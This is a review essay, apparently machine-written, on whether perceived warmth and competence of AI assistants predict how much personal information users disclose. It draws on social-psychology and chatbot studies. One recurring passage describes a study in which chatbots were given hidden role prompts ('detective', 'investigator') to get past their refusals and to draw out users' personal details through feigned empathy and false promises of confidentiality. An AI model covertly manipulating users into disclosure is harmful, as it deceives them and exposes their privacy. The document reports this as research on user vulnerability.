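# Warmth, Competence and Personal Disclosure to AI Assistants: Does the Stereotype Content Model Predict What Users Reveal?

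## Warmth, competence and what people tell AI assistants

The Stereotype Content Model (SCM) is a theory in social psychology that people judge each other on two dimensions, warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can carry out their intentions). Psychologists developed it to explain stereotypes about groups such as the elderly or the rich, and researchers later applied it to brands, robots and chatbots. Its application to chatbots has practical importance because people tell these programs a good deal about themselves.

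Suppose a warehouse clerk with a bad back asks an AI assistant whether she can afford to cut her hours. The assistant sympathises about the pain, says that plenty of people face the same choice, and then asks how old she is, what the doctor found and what she earns. These are sensible questions, and a human financial adviser would ask them too. But she could look up an adviser's licence or talk to a colleague who had used him, whereas with the assistant she has only the conversation to go on. She can tell that it is being nice to her, but she doesn't know enough about pensions to check its arithmetic, and she can't see the instructions behind its replies.

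In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) had 502 people each talk to one of twelve chatbots. Nine of the chatbots had hidden instructions to collect personal details during an ordinary chat. Participants often gave their age, but less often gave their health conditions or income.

### The two dimensions

The theory dates from 2002, when Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues argued against treating prejudice as plain dislike in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. They proposed that people who meet a stranger want to know what the stranger intends towards them and how capable the stranger is of doing it. Warmth is the judgement about intent, and competence is the judgement about capability. Someone can be kind but incompetent, or competent but selfish, and Fiske and colleagues expected many stereotypes to be mixed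 in this way.

Warmth has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2006), a later review by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, counts friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality as warmth, and intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy as competence. This breadth causes trouble with AI assistants because users can see friendliness, but not honesty, in the first line of a reply.

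Warmth and competence combine in four ways, each with its own typical emotion. The example groups come from the 2002 American surveys, and the examples reflect stereotypes, not facts about the groups.

| Warmth | Competence | Example group | Typical emotion | Social position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | One's own group, close allies | Pride, admiration | High status, not competing |
| High | Low | Elderly people | Pity, sympathy | Low status, not competing |
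| Low | High | Rich people | Envy, jealousy | High status, competing |
| Low | Low | Welfare recipients | Contempt, disgust | Low status, competing |

The last column holds the two social cues that, on this theory, produce the judgements. A group that competes with one's own for jobs, money or power looks cold. A group with prestigious jobs and economic success looks competent. (It could have gone otherwise: people might have put high status down to luck or inheritance and thought its holders stupid.)

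Fiske and colleagues tested this with surveys. In the first, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups from 1 to 5 on traits such as "sincere" and "intelligent". Participants were asked how American society views each group, not what they personally thought. The researchers then used cluster analysis to sort the groups by how similar their ratings were. Students rated the cluster with rich people, businesswomen and feminists 4.04 for competence and 3.12 for warmth, and the cluster with housewives and elderly people 2.49 for competence and 3.62 for warmth. Roughly half the groups had one of these two mixed stereotypes. A second survey, of 148 students, added groups the raters belonged to. Students, Christians and middle-class people were rated high on both dimensions, a combination missing from the first survey. Five more samples, ranging from Colorado undergraduates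 to retirees in Illinois, produced much the same pattern with a list of only six groups.

In the last survey, 55 students rated emotions toward social groups. As expected, groups seen as warm but incompetent drew pity, and those seen as competent but cold drew envy. The results were less clear for groups seen as both cold and incompetent, because poor people, welfare recipients and homeless people drew more pity (3.39 out of 5) than contempt (2.50).

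Status predicted competence better than competition predicted warmth. Across the group averages in the first survey, status correlated with competence at 0.98 among students and 0.97 among the other adults, while competition correlated with warmth at −0.68 and −0.53. The gap was wider within individual raters, at 0.83 and 0.64 for status and competence but only −0.22 and −0.11 for competition and warmth. Fiske and colleagues suspected fatigue, since that questionnaire had 598 questions, and the individual-level correlation between competition and warmth did strengthen with lighter questionnaires, to −0.31 and then −0.36. Even so, the theory's account of where warmth comes from is weaker than its account of competence, and a friendly chatbot's appeal depends on warmth. The participants also rated groups on paper, without meeting or confiding in anyone.

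### Do people judge AI this way?

People seem to think about AI systems in terms of warmth and competence. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) report nine studies with 3,300 participants in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*. In one study, 99 people wrote a few sentences each about systems such as Siri, AlphaGo and Netflix's film recommender, and a dictionary program sorted their words by topic. On average, 9.4 per cent of the content concerned warmth and 10.7 per cent concerned competence, more than for other common dimensions of impressions.

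The competition and status cues carry over to AI systems with some adjustment. People saw a system as warmer when its interests aligned with human interests, which is the opposite of competition. Status is harder to transfer because there is no agreed meaning of high status for an algorithm. McKee and colleagues therefore also looked at autonomy, and found that people judged systems that operated independently of human direction to be more competent.

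Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models*, found that people rated these newer systems about as warm as other humans, and more competent. If that holds for the clerk, she assumes the assistant is competent before it has demonstrated any skill.

### Where a persona comes from

A persona is the character an assistant presents through its name, appearance, tone and behaviour. It need not follow from anything in the underlying model, since the same model can act as a brisk analyst in one chat window and a sympathetic friend in another.

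The easiest way to shape how warm or competent an AI assistant seems is to describe it. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) tested short labels for a conversational agent and kept one for each of the SCM's four combinations of high or low warmth and competence. "Trained professional travel assistant" came across as warm and competent, "shrewd travel executive" as competent but cold, "toddler" as warm but incompetent, and "inexperienced teenager" as neither. Designers can also add a human-like picture, a name, a voice or gestures. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* treats all of these as social cues, but it ranks conversation in ordinary language, which every chatbot already uses, among the strongest.

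With language models, most of the work happens in the system prompt: text that the operator (the company or person running the assistant) gives the model to guide its replies, and that users normally don't see. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, printed theirs. It defines competence by traits such as intelligence, efficiency and confidence, and warmth by friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness and sincerity. It tells the model to work these into a conversation of short replies without mentioning the prompt. The researchers then set each dimension to minimal, medium or maximal. Participants noticed. On a seven-point scale they rated the maximally warm chatbot 2.83 points warmer than the minimally warm one, and the gap for competence was 2.97 points. (More competence also brought higher warmth ratings, an instance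 of the halo effect, in which one good impression lifts another.)

Such a prompt can make a model friendlier, make its answers worse, or make them sound more confident, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Ratings of competence therefore measure perceived competence. Actual competence, meaning how accurate the answers are, has to be checked separately, and few users are in a position to do that.

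The chatbots that Zhan and colleagues built show how much a chatbot's apparent character can differ from its instructions. The models refused plain requests to ask users for personal information, so the researchers gave them a role such as "investigator" or "detective" and the task of building a profile. One version added instructions to respond with empathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences, validate the user's feelings and promise confidentiality. Every version appeared in the same simple text interface. Participants who used the empathetic version met something like a good listener and did not see the role assigned in the prompt.

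Developers can also train a model to be warm without being instructed to. In warmth fine-tuning, they train it further on friendlier, more empathetic versions of its answers.

### Why people respond socially to a program

The standard explanation for why people respond to warmth from a chatbot goes back to experiments that Clifford Nass and colleagues ran in the 1990s, under the name Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed these experiments in *Machines and Mindlessness* and reported that people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. People did this "mindlessly", out of habit rather than because they believed the machine had feelings. The proposed reason was that human brains evolved when only living creatures showed rich social behaviour, so they react to social signals automatically, whatever the source.

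The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants some facts, quizzed them, and praised its own teaching. Half the participants then rated its performance on the same computer, and half on an identical one in another room. With ten people in each condition, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if people were trying not to hurt the first computer's feelings.

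Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants. This time the average was 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar attributes the change to novelty, since a computer that commented on someone's work was strange in the early 1990s and is ordinary now. If so, people should also respond less socially to chatbots once they are used to them. Heyselaar also mentions another possibility, that participants today assume all computers share data and were therefore polite in both conditions. Both new averages are close to the old polite one, which fits this second explanation rather well, though comparing raw scores across thirty years and two countries is shaky.

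A desktop computer that refers to itself as "this computer" is a poor stand-in for a current assistant. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should still apply to chatbots, because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another proposal, that frequent users gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines, which replace the habits they carried over from dealing with people. People would then still respond to machines socially, but not necessarily as they respond to each other.

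McKee and colleagues found this kind of mixture in three small studies of 30 people each. Participants credited AI systems with more intentions and more of a mind of their own than everyday tools with similar uses. They also thought politeness was more appropriate toward the AI systems, but reported no more gratitude toward them than toward the tools. Individuals also differ. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, one person compared talking to the empathetic chatbot to chatting with a friend on a messaging app, while another objected to its questions with "You're just an AI".

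### What counts as disclosure

Disclosure means telling another party something about oneself. Researchers measure it in four ways, and the choice matters more than it might seem.

Willingness is what people say they would reveal when asked in a questionnaire. The number of items is how many personal facts they reveal in an actual conversation. Sensitivity is how private those facts are, so a diagnosis counts as more sensitive than a hobby. Truthfulness is whether the facts are correct and precise enough to be useful.

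Zhan and colleagues used a language model to search the transcripts for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers, and had a researcher code 60 of the conversations by hand. The two codings agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). To assess truthfulness, they asked participants afterwards whether they had given false data, and compared a sample of the answers with the recruitment site's records. Among participants whose details they could check, the records supported the answers of 40 of the 41 who admitted giving false data and 17 of the 20 who said they had been honest. However, the records covered only basics such as age, gender, country and employment, so this check could not detect lies about illness or salary.

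Suppose the clerk fills in a questionnaire before the chat and rates her willingness to tell an AI about her health and money at 2 out of 5. In the chat, she says that she is in her forties, has a slipped disc, works in a warehouse, lives in Leeds, has two children and earns £24,000, although she actually earns £31,000.

| Measure | The clerk's score |
|---|---|
| Willingness | 2 out of 5 |
| Number of items | 6 |
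| Sensitivity | 2 of the 6 are sensitive (health, income) |
| Truthfulness | 4 true, 1 vague (age), 1 false (income) |

A user might say in a survey that she is reluctant to share personal information, then give an assistant several false details, including a made-up salary. A simple count of disclosures would make her look forthcoming, even though the company would not learn what she earns. Another user who truthfully mentions only his epilepsy scores a single item but has arguably revealed more. Counts also depend on what the assistant asks. Zhan and colleagues point out that their transcripts may contain few sensitive facts because users were cautious or because the chatbots seldom asked for them.

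### The question

Whether warmth and competence predict what people reveal to an assistant is several questions, which could have different answers. One is whether people reveal more to a warmer persona. Another is whether they reveal more to a more competent one, and it matters whether users have evidence of competence or only an impression of it. A third is whether warmth and competence trade off, as the compensation effect suggests. When people compare two targets, they tend to see the warmer one as less competent. If that held for assistants, a designer who made an assistant more charming would also make it less credible.

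It is still unclear whether either judgement affects how much a user reveals. The clerk might like the assistant and doubt its arithmetic, but still give it her medical history because she wants the calculation done. Or she might think it both kind and clever but not tell it her salary, perhaps because she remembers that, as Kadambi and colleagues put it, what a user tells an AI "friend" goes to a company. Trust and disclosure are different, so evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

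Too few studies examine both the warmth and competence of a chatbot and what people reveal to it. Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth and competence with some care and asked participants ten questions after every second exchange, but none of the questions were about what the participants had revealed. Zhan and colleagues counted what people revealed and asked them about trust and privacy risk, but not about how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

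## What the theory predicts about disclosure

The SCM makes no claim about what people disclose. Predicting disclosure from it requires further assumptions about whether judgements of warmth and competence affect each other, which matters more, and how a favourable judgement of someone leads people to disclose personal information to them. Psychologists have debated for decades how the two judgements relate. The link between judgement and disclosure has to come from other theories.

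### Do warmth and competence trade off?

The SCM doesn't posit a general trade-off between warmth and competence, despite its many examples of mixed stereotypes (kind but helpless, clever but cold). Competition and status are separate cues, and a group can be high or low on each. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, attribute mixed stereotypes to particular social positions. People credit subordinate groups with warmth as long as those groups pose no threat, and they grudgingly respect successful rivals. They can hold such views without feeling a contradiction because the flattering and unflattering traits lie on different dimensions. None of this implies that a friendlier chatbot would seem less competent.

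The trade-off comes from a separate line of work that Vincent Yzerbyt, Charles Judd and others began in 2005. Schmitz and Yzerbyt's *Direct and indirect dimensional compensation* describes an early study of how French and Belgian people saw each other. Both groups saw the French as more competent and the Belgians as warmer. Swiss participants did too, but less strongly.

National stereotypes come with a lot of history, so Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, tried to produce the effect from scratch. Across four studies they set where a target stood on one dimension and looked at what happened on the other. Participants might read, for example, about things that members of two unfamiliar groups had done. These behaviours made one group look clearly more competent but left both groups equally ambiguous on warmth. Participants nonetheless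 rated the more competent group as colder. It also worked the other way, with the warmer group seeming less competent, but this effect was somewhat weaker. (That is the direction that matters for someone designing a friendly assistant.)

Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009), in *You want to appear competent?*, used the same behaviours with 79 Colorado students, but gave information on both warmth and competence. Some students read about a warm, incompetent group and a cold, competent one, while others read about a warm, competent group and a cold, incompetent one. On a scale from −4 to 4, students rated the competent group's competence at 2.89 when it was cold and 1.99 when it was warm, even though the mix of clever and foolish behaviours was the same. This is surprising because when people rated the behaviours one at a time, the nicer ones also seemed slightly more competent.

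Schmitz and Yzerbyt list four possible motives for compensation. Members of different groups may want to get along, and giving each group a virtue helps. People like to believe that society is fair. Low-status groups want something to be proud of, and high-status groups don't want to look prejudiced. Most of these motives need groups with something at stake, and a user has no obvious need to be fair to a chatbot. But people who belong to neither group also compensate, even on reaction-time tests, which leave little room for politeness. Motives of this kind therefore can't fully explain compensation.

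Psychologists have documented the halo effect for longer, since the 1920s. According to In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, people tend to see a warm individual as competent too, but trade warmth off against competence when they judge whole groups. Users meet an assistant as an individual, so by this rule they should see a warm assistant as competent too.

The rule is too simple, because the way people make the judgement also matters. In *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception*, Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt (2019) asked 68 people to rate 50 photographs of faces for warmth and intelligence on seven-point scales, finishing all the faces on one trait before starting on the other. A face rated one point higher for warmth was rated about 0.25 points higher for intelligence, which is a halo effect. Another 33 people rated the same faces, but scored each face on both traits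 before moving to the next. Their ratings showed no overall link between the traits. Faces with higher average warmth ratings had lower average intelligence ratings, but participants who gave higher warmth ratings in general also gave higher intelligence ratings.

Compensation doesn't strictly need two targets either. In *An advantage of appearing mean or lazy*, Kervyn, Bergsieker and colleagues (2016) described a single person, "MD", to 80 students using five traits. One trait, "industrious", concerned competence, and the other four were either all pleasant or all unpleasant. Students rated the unpleasant MD at 6.70 out of 9 for competence and the pleasant one at 6.13. The proposed explanation is that people silently compare a stranger with their idea of the average person. But the unpleasant MD was cold, disagreeable, unsociable and irritable, and few companies would release an assistant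 like that. Companies usually choose between a friendly persona and a neutral one, which is a much milder contrast.

The clerk from the earlier example uses one assistant and never fills in a rating scale, so she will probably extend a halo to it. If it is kind about her back, she will tend to think it knows about pensions. Kadambi and colleagues did find a halo with chatbots, though there competence raised warmth. Someone who tries a cheerful assistant and a curt one side by side, and wonders which is cleverer, is more like the participants who compensated. Chatbot experiments may therefore produce conflicting results on the trade-off because they differ in whether participants saw one persona or several, and in how the questionnaire laid out the ratings.

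### Does warmth come first?

According to *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, people judge warmth before competence, and warmth has more influence on how they feel and act. The paper's explanation is evolutionary, since whether a stranger means harm matters more for survival than whether the stranger can cause it. If this carries over to AI assistants, users will judge an assistant's warmth before its competence.

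Cuddy and colleagues review a good deal of supporting evidence. People recognise words about warmth faster than words about competence. When they see a face for a tenth of a second, they judge its trustworthiness more reliably than its competence. In one study, warmth accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's overall impressions of others they knew, and competence for 29 per cent. But an overall impression largely reflects how much we like someone, and we tend to like kind people. Warmth might count for less when someone is deciding whose advice to take.

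Many textbooks trace the primacy of warmth to Solomon Asch, who found in 1946 that changing one word in a list of someone's traits from "warm" to "cold" changed people's impressions a lot. A preregistered replication with 1,023 participants, published under Asch's title, *Forming Impressions of Personality*, found no evidence that warmth has primacy. Among participants whose list included "warm", 55.3 per cent ranked "intelligent" as the trait that mattered most to their impression, and only 19.5 per cent chose "warm", which is about what chance would give with seven traits. When the rest of the list consisted of traits like "obedient", "weak" and "shallow", warmth ranked last. People may not know what influenced them, so the rankings could be wrong, but participants' written descriptions also mentioned intelligence as often as warmth.

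Fiske, one of the theory's developers, has since conceded some of this in *Navigating the Social World* (2021), a paper written with Abele, Ellemers and other proponents of what are, between them, five competing models of social judgement. The paper acknowledges that the SCM "had never tested" its premise that people look for warmth first, and that "first" can mean different things. People judge warmth faster, and usually give it more weight when they expect to deal with someone, but competence is easier to observe and agree on because qualifications and test results are more or less public. Competence probably loses this advantage with AI assistants, because few users can check the answers.

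Cuddy and colleagues note that competence matters more when someone's own fortunes depend on it, as an employee's depend on the boss's competence. The clerk is in this position because a wrong answer about her pension would cost her money, but someone who wants company at midnight is not. The relative weight of warmth and competence may therefore differ between uses of the same assistant.

People treat warm behaviour as weak evidence of character because anyone can produce it at will. As Cuddy and colleagues put it, "even evil people may be nice when it suits them". A single unkind act therefore counts for more than a single kind one. By contrast, people assume that nobody can fake competence, so one clever performance counts for a lot and a few mistakes do little damage. By this logic, users should be wary of friendly personas and give almost no weight to friendliness that an operator can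 switch on with a sentence in the system prompt. They may also give an assistant too much credit for one impressive answer.

### Friendliness, honesty and the rival models

Several psychologists think warmth combines sociability (being friendly and pleasant) and morality (being honest and trustworthy), and that someone can have one without the other. One of the five models treats these as separate dimensions, and Abele and colleagues describe its version of morality as "deep-level intentions" and its version of sociability as "surface-level demeanor". In that model, morality matters most when people decide whether to trust or depend on someone.

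The distinction between sociability and morality matters for AI assistants because a persona can easily show sociability, but users mostly cannot see what they would need to judge honesty: whether the operator stores the conversation, who reads it, and whether the assistant has instructions to draw out personal details. The empathetic chatbot that Zhan and colleagues built promised confidentiality, which is a claim to morality, but its users could not test that claim. If disclosure depends on morality, friendliness should increase disclosure only as far as users take it as a sign of honest intentions. They probably do to some degree, since ratings of sociability and morality tend to correlate slightly more with each other than either does with competence.

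The five models disagree about more than this.

| Model | Dimensions | Which has priority | How the dimensions relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype Content | Warmth, competence | Warmth matters most, but competence is easier to detect | Usually unrelated; positive in very equal, very peaceful or very conflict-ridden societies |
| Dimensional Compensation | Warmth, competence | Mostly competence | Negative when people compare two groups of moderately different status |
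| Dual Perspective | Communion (like warmth), agency (like competence plus assertiveness) | Communion when judging others, agency when judging oneself | Positive for other people, unrelated for oneself |
| Behavioral Regulation | Morality, sociability, competence | Morality | Unrelated when people judge members of their own group |
| Agency-Beliefs-Communion | Agency (including status), beliefs, communion | Agency and beliefs | Depends on who is judging |

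Four of the five camps now accept a compromise with two broad dimensions, one made up of friendliness and morality and the other of ability and assertiveness. Supporters of the Agency-Beliefs-Communion model do not accept it. They think people also sort each other from conservative to progressive, and judge as warm those who resemble themselves in status and beliefs. In their experiments, participants gave more money to members of groups they saw as similar to themselves. This suggests that users would confide in an assistant whose persona seems to share their outlook, whether or not it is especially friendly. An experiment that varied only warmth and competence would not test this prediction.

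### From judgement to behaviour

An extension of the SCM, the BIAS map (for "behavior from intergroup affect and stereotypes"), deals with behaviour. Warmth predicts active behaviour, in that people help groups they see as warm and attack or harass groups they see as cold. Competence predicts passive behaviour, in that people go along with groups they see as competent when it is convenient, and neglect those they see as incompetent. These perceptions affect behaviour through emotions. Pity, for instance, leads people both to help the elderly and to ignore them.

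The map doesn't include disclosure, and none of its four behaviours matches it well. All four are ways of helping or harming someone else, whereas disclosure mainly exposes the person who discloses. The nearest match may be convenient cooperation. Cuddy and colleagues give the example of people who shop at stores run by outsiders they resent, because the stores are useful. Many people may use AI assistants in the same way. If so, competence would drive disclosure and warmth would be welcome but not necessary, which is roughly the opposite of what the primacy of warmth suggests.

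Research on trust offers a better connection. A common definition of trust is willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose actions one can't control. This describes disclosure rather well, since the clerk can't take back her diagnosis once she has typed it. A standard model from organisational research gives three grounds for trust: ability, benevolence (caring about the other person's good) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Ability is close to competence. Benevolence and integrity fall under warmth in the SCM's broad sense, but neither is the same as a friendly manner, since a charming salesman may not care about his customer's good at all.

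Trust alone does not account for what the user wants. Privacy calculus theory holds that people weigh the benefits they expect from disclosure against the risk of harm. Competence should raise the benefit, because users gain more from telling their salary to an assistant that can use it properly. Integrity should lower the risk. Friendliness changes neither directly, though it may make the conversation more enjoyable or the risk easier to forget. Under this theory, competence could also raise the risk, because a more capable system could do more with the data. Cuddy and colleagues similarly argue that a person's competence matters more in an enemy than in a friend.

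People may not do much calculating in the middle of a chat. The clerk may give her age simply because the assistant asked, or confide in it in return for its sympathy, as people do with each other. Through this second habit, reciprocity, warmth can lead to disclosure without first changing how much she trusts the assistant or how risky disclosure seems.

*I, chatbot!* (Pizzi, Vannucci and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these steps in one model. In it, customers who see a chatbot as warm and competent are less sceptical of it, which leads them to trust the company that hosts it more, and that trust makes them more willing to disclose personal information. Two experiments with a working chatbot on mock car-rental and travel-insurance websites supported the model, though competence reduced scepticism only among people who felt they were good at detecting others' intentions. Customers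 may trust a company more because its chatbot is pleasant, even though a pleasant persona is very weak evidence of how the company handles their records.

### The trade-off as a formula

A simple formula helps to show how much the trade-off could matter:

D = a + bW + cC

In the equation D = a + bW + cC, D is the amount a user discloses, such as the number of personal facts, and W and C are the user's ratings of the assistant's warmth and competence. The constant a is the amount the user would disclose regardless of these ratings. The coefficient b is the extra disclosure from one more point of warmth with competence held fixed, and c is the extra disclosure from one more point of competence with warmth held fixed.

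Suppose a designer makes the assistant one point warmer, and this shifts perceived competence by s points, where s is negative if there is compensation and positive if there is a halo. Disclosure changes by b directly and by cs through competence, for a total of b + cs. The numbers below are invented.

| b | c | s | Change in disclosure (b + cs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.55 |
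| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

In the top row, where b is 0.4 and c is 0.3, compensation weakens the effect of warmth but doesn't reverse it. When users care mainly about competence, as in the bottom row, making the assistant friendlier leads them to disclose less. In general, warmth reduces disclosure when perceived competence falls by more than b/c points for each point of warmth. That threshold is about 1.33 points in the top row and 0.17 in the bottom one.

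The studies of people give a rough idea of realistic values for s. The pleasant MD scored 3.34 points higher than the unpleasant one on warmth and 0.57 lower on competence, which makes s about −0.17. The faces that participants rated on one trait at a time give about +0.25, but this is only a correlation. Both values are much smaller in size than the 0.5 in the table. With s at −0.17, the top row's effect would be about +0.35 and the bottom row's about zero. So unless users care several times as much about competence as about warmth, the trade-off is a fairly small correction.

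The formula also explains why two sound studies could report different effects of warmth. An experiment that makes a persona friendlier and counts disclosures measures b + cs, whereas a survey that enters ratings of both warmth and competence into one statistical model estimates b alone. When the halo is strong, the two ratings also rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a survey. *Too old to telework?*, a study of hiring, had this problem and analysed the ratings separately because the effects shrank when both were in the same model. An experiment can avoid much of the problem by varying warmth and competence independently.

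Warmth might matter only if the assistant also seems competent, since there is little point in confiding in a kind assistant that can't help. To allow for this, the formula needs an extra term, dWC, with the lowest rating on each scale counted as zero. One more point of warmth, with competence held fixed, then adds b + dC. If b is zero and d is 0.1 (again, invented values), an extra point of warmth adds nothing for an assistant with a competence score of zero and 0.6 for one with a score of 6.

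### Four rival predictions

These theories support four predictions. Reciprocity and the primacy of warmth both suggest that warmth affects disclosure more than competence does. The account of trust as ability, benevolence and integrity suggests that warmth and competence each increase disclosure independently, at least if users read friendliness as goodwill. But the same account could also mean that neither works without the other, because people seldom trust someone who is kind but useless, or capable but hostile. Finally, neither may matter much. On the privacy calculus, the user's need for an answer and her opinion of the operator could outweigh anything about the persona, and the number of questions the assistant asks might matter more than how nicely it asks them.

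An experiment with four personas could distinguish between these predictions. The table gives the average number of personal facts users might disclose under each prediction, again with invented figures.

| Prediction | Cold, incompetent | Warm, incompetent | Cold, competent | Warm, competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth dominates | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Both add up | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Each needs the other | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
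| Neither matters much | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Competence in this table means perceived competence, which Wu and colleagues found to be high for language models. An assistant whose answers nobody has checked therefore probably belongs in the right-hand half. In that half, under every prediction except the last, users reveal more personal facts to an assistant with a warmer persona, even if its answers are wrong.

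## Experiments on trust, perceived risk and checking

Before the clerk types her salary into the chat, she has probably decided whether to believe the assistant, whether it could harm her and whether to check what it tells her about pensions. Researchers have varied the warmth or competence of AI systems and measured trust, perceived risk and checking. None of these experiments recorded what people disclosed, so they are only indirect evidence about disclosure. Some are better evidence on the trade-off between warmth and competence, because they measured how changing one impression affected the other.

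### Early experiments with pictures and games

Seiler and Schär (2021), in *Chatbots, Conversational Interfaces, and the Stereotype Content Model*, showed 140 people, mostly students, one of three screenshots of the same short chatbot conversation. Participants didn't talk to a chatbot themselves. In one screenshot, the chatbot had a photograph of a salesman who looked warm and competent. In another, the salesman looked neither warm nor competent, and the third had no photograph. On seven-point scales, the version with the warm, competent-looking salesman scored 0.77 points higher for warmth and 1.04 higher for competence than the version with no photograph, but trust was almost the same (4.51 against 4.43).

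Warmth and competence rose together here because Seiler and Schär chose a photograph that would raise both. Participants rated the unpleasant salesman less warm than the chatbot with no photograph (3.13 against 3.82) but slightly more competent (4.29 against 3.97), which looks like compensation. However, Seiler and Schär did not test that comparison, and with about 50 people in each group, the difference in competence could easily be chance.

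McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, varied what an AI player did instead of how it looked. In their game, Coins, two players collect coins in a small room. Any coin earns a point, but taking one in the other player's colour costs that player two points. The researchers trained some agents to maximise only their own score and others to weigh both players' scores. They also made one agent of each kind clumsy by overriding half its moves. Participants saw the agents that weighed both scores as warmer, and the agents whose moves were not overridden as more competent.

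In the first of three studies, 101 people played with all four agents and preferred both considerate agents to both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the less competent one, presumably because a skilled selfish agent takes more of the player's coins. In the last study, 301 people each played a round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of its warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the score did. People chatting with an assistant usually have no score, so their impressions may matter even more.

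### Trust in the answers

Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, published in April 2026, is closer to ordinary use of an assistant. Of its 115 participants, 58 talked to a chatbot that varied in warmth and competence, and the other 57 to one that varied in empathy. Both chatbots ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each of the 58 experienced all nine combinations of minimal, medium and maximal warmth and competence twice, and discussed a single topic throughout, either biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships. The table shows how their average ratings on seven-point scales changed when the researchers raised one dimension from minimal to maximal.

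| Rating | Effect of more warmth | Effect of more competence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Frustration | −0.74 | −2.16 |
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | No reliable effect |
| Similarity to the user | +1.03 | +0.77 |
| Closeness to the user | +0.76 | +0.41 |
| Perceived warmth | +2.83 | +0.86 |
| Perceived competence | +0.40 | +2.97 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but only warmth made the chatbot seem more human. The two did not interact in their effect on trust, as competence raised it about as much for a cold chatbot as for a warm one. This goes against the prediction that neither quality has an effect without the other.

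Warmth and competence did not trade off either. The halo effect ran in both directions, and participants rated the warmest chatbot 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. This is a little surprising because each participant rated both qualities for nine versions in turn, and the overall halo disappeared when people rated faces that way. But participants never had to say which of two chatbots was more competent, and the instructions for one quality may have affected the other. A model told to be incompetent may write unhelpful replies, which can seem unkind.

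In the earlier formula, s was the change in perceived competence for each extra point of warmth. Here it is about +0.14 (0.40 divided by 2.83). The same formula can describe trust instead of disclosure. If the instructions affected trust only through perceived warmth and competence, the table implies that each point of warmth directly raised trust by about 0.11 points and each point of competence raised it by about 0.75. Half of warmth's modest total effect would then have come from the halo, because participants also saw the friendlier chatbot as more competent. If they had instead marked it down for competence at the rate students did for the pleasant "MD" (s = −0.17), the extra friendliness would have added almost no trust.

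Most of the gains in trust came at the bottom of the scale. Going from minimal to medium competence raised trust by 1.97 points, while going from medium to maximal raised it by only 0.34. For warmth, the first step raised trust by 0.54 points and the second by almost nothing. Few companies would release a minimally competent assistant, so the step from medium to maximal is more realistic, and neither quality raised trust much at that step.

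A minimally competent chatbot's answers presumably look poor to anyone. Kadambi and colleagues didn't score the answers for accuracy, so they can show that people distrust a chatbot that seems incompetent, but not that people would notice when a fluent, confident one was wrong. Their tests also give little support to their claim that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating. Warmth reduced frustration on average, and its effect on human-likeness did not reliably depend on competence.

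The results on empathy suggest that a chatbot earns more trust by showing that it understands the user's point of view than by sharing the user's feelings. When the chatbot showed the most understanding, trust was 0.50 points higher than when it showed the least, and the chatbot also seemed more competent. When it shared the user's feelings, it seemed up to 1.31 points warmer, but trust did not increase. On this evidence, the clerk's assistant would gain more credibility by showing that it understands why she wants to cut her hours than by sympathising about her back.

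Discussing healthy living or relationships made people feel closer to the chatbot than discussing biology or history did (2.51 against 1.68), but did not make them trust it more. If closeness affects disclosure, a trust rating might not capture that effect.

The participants were 20.7 years old on average, and many came from a university's pool of student volunteers. They answered a single question about trust, and a student who has just asked about cell biology may well take the question to mean trust in the answers. Older people with money or health at stake might respond differently.

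### Feeling safe

Xiao, Yazan and Situmeang found a different pattern in *Rethinking Conversation Styles of Chatbots from the Customer Perspective* (2025). Their 320 participants each encountered one of four online shopping chatbots, whose style was either warm or cold and either competent or incompetent. Only a warm style lowered perceived risk, and only a competent style made customers more willing to accept the chatbot. Both strengthened the tie that customers felt. The researchers also found that style didn't affect perceived risk by way of acceptance. Warmth and competence thus seem to have worked largely independently.

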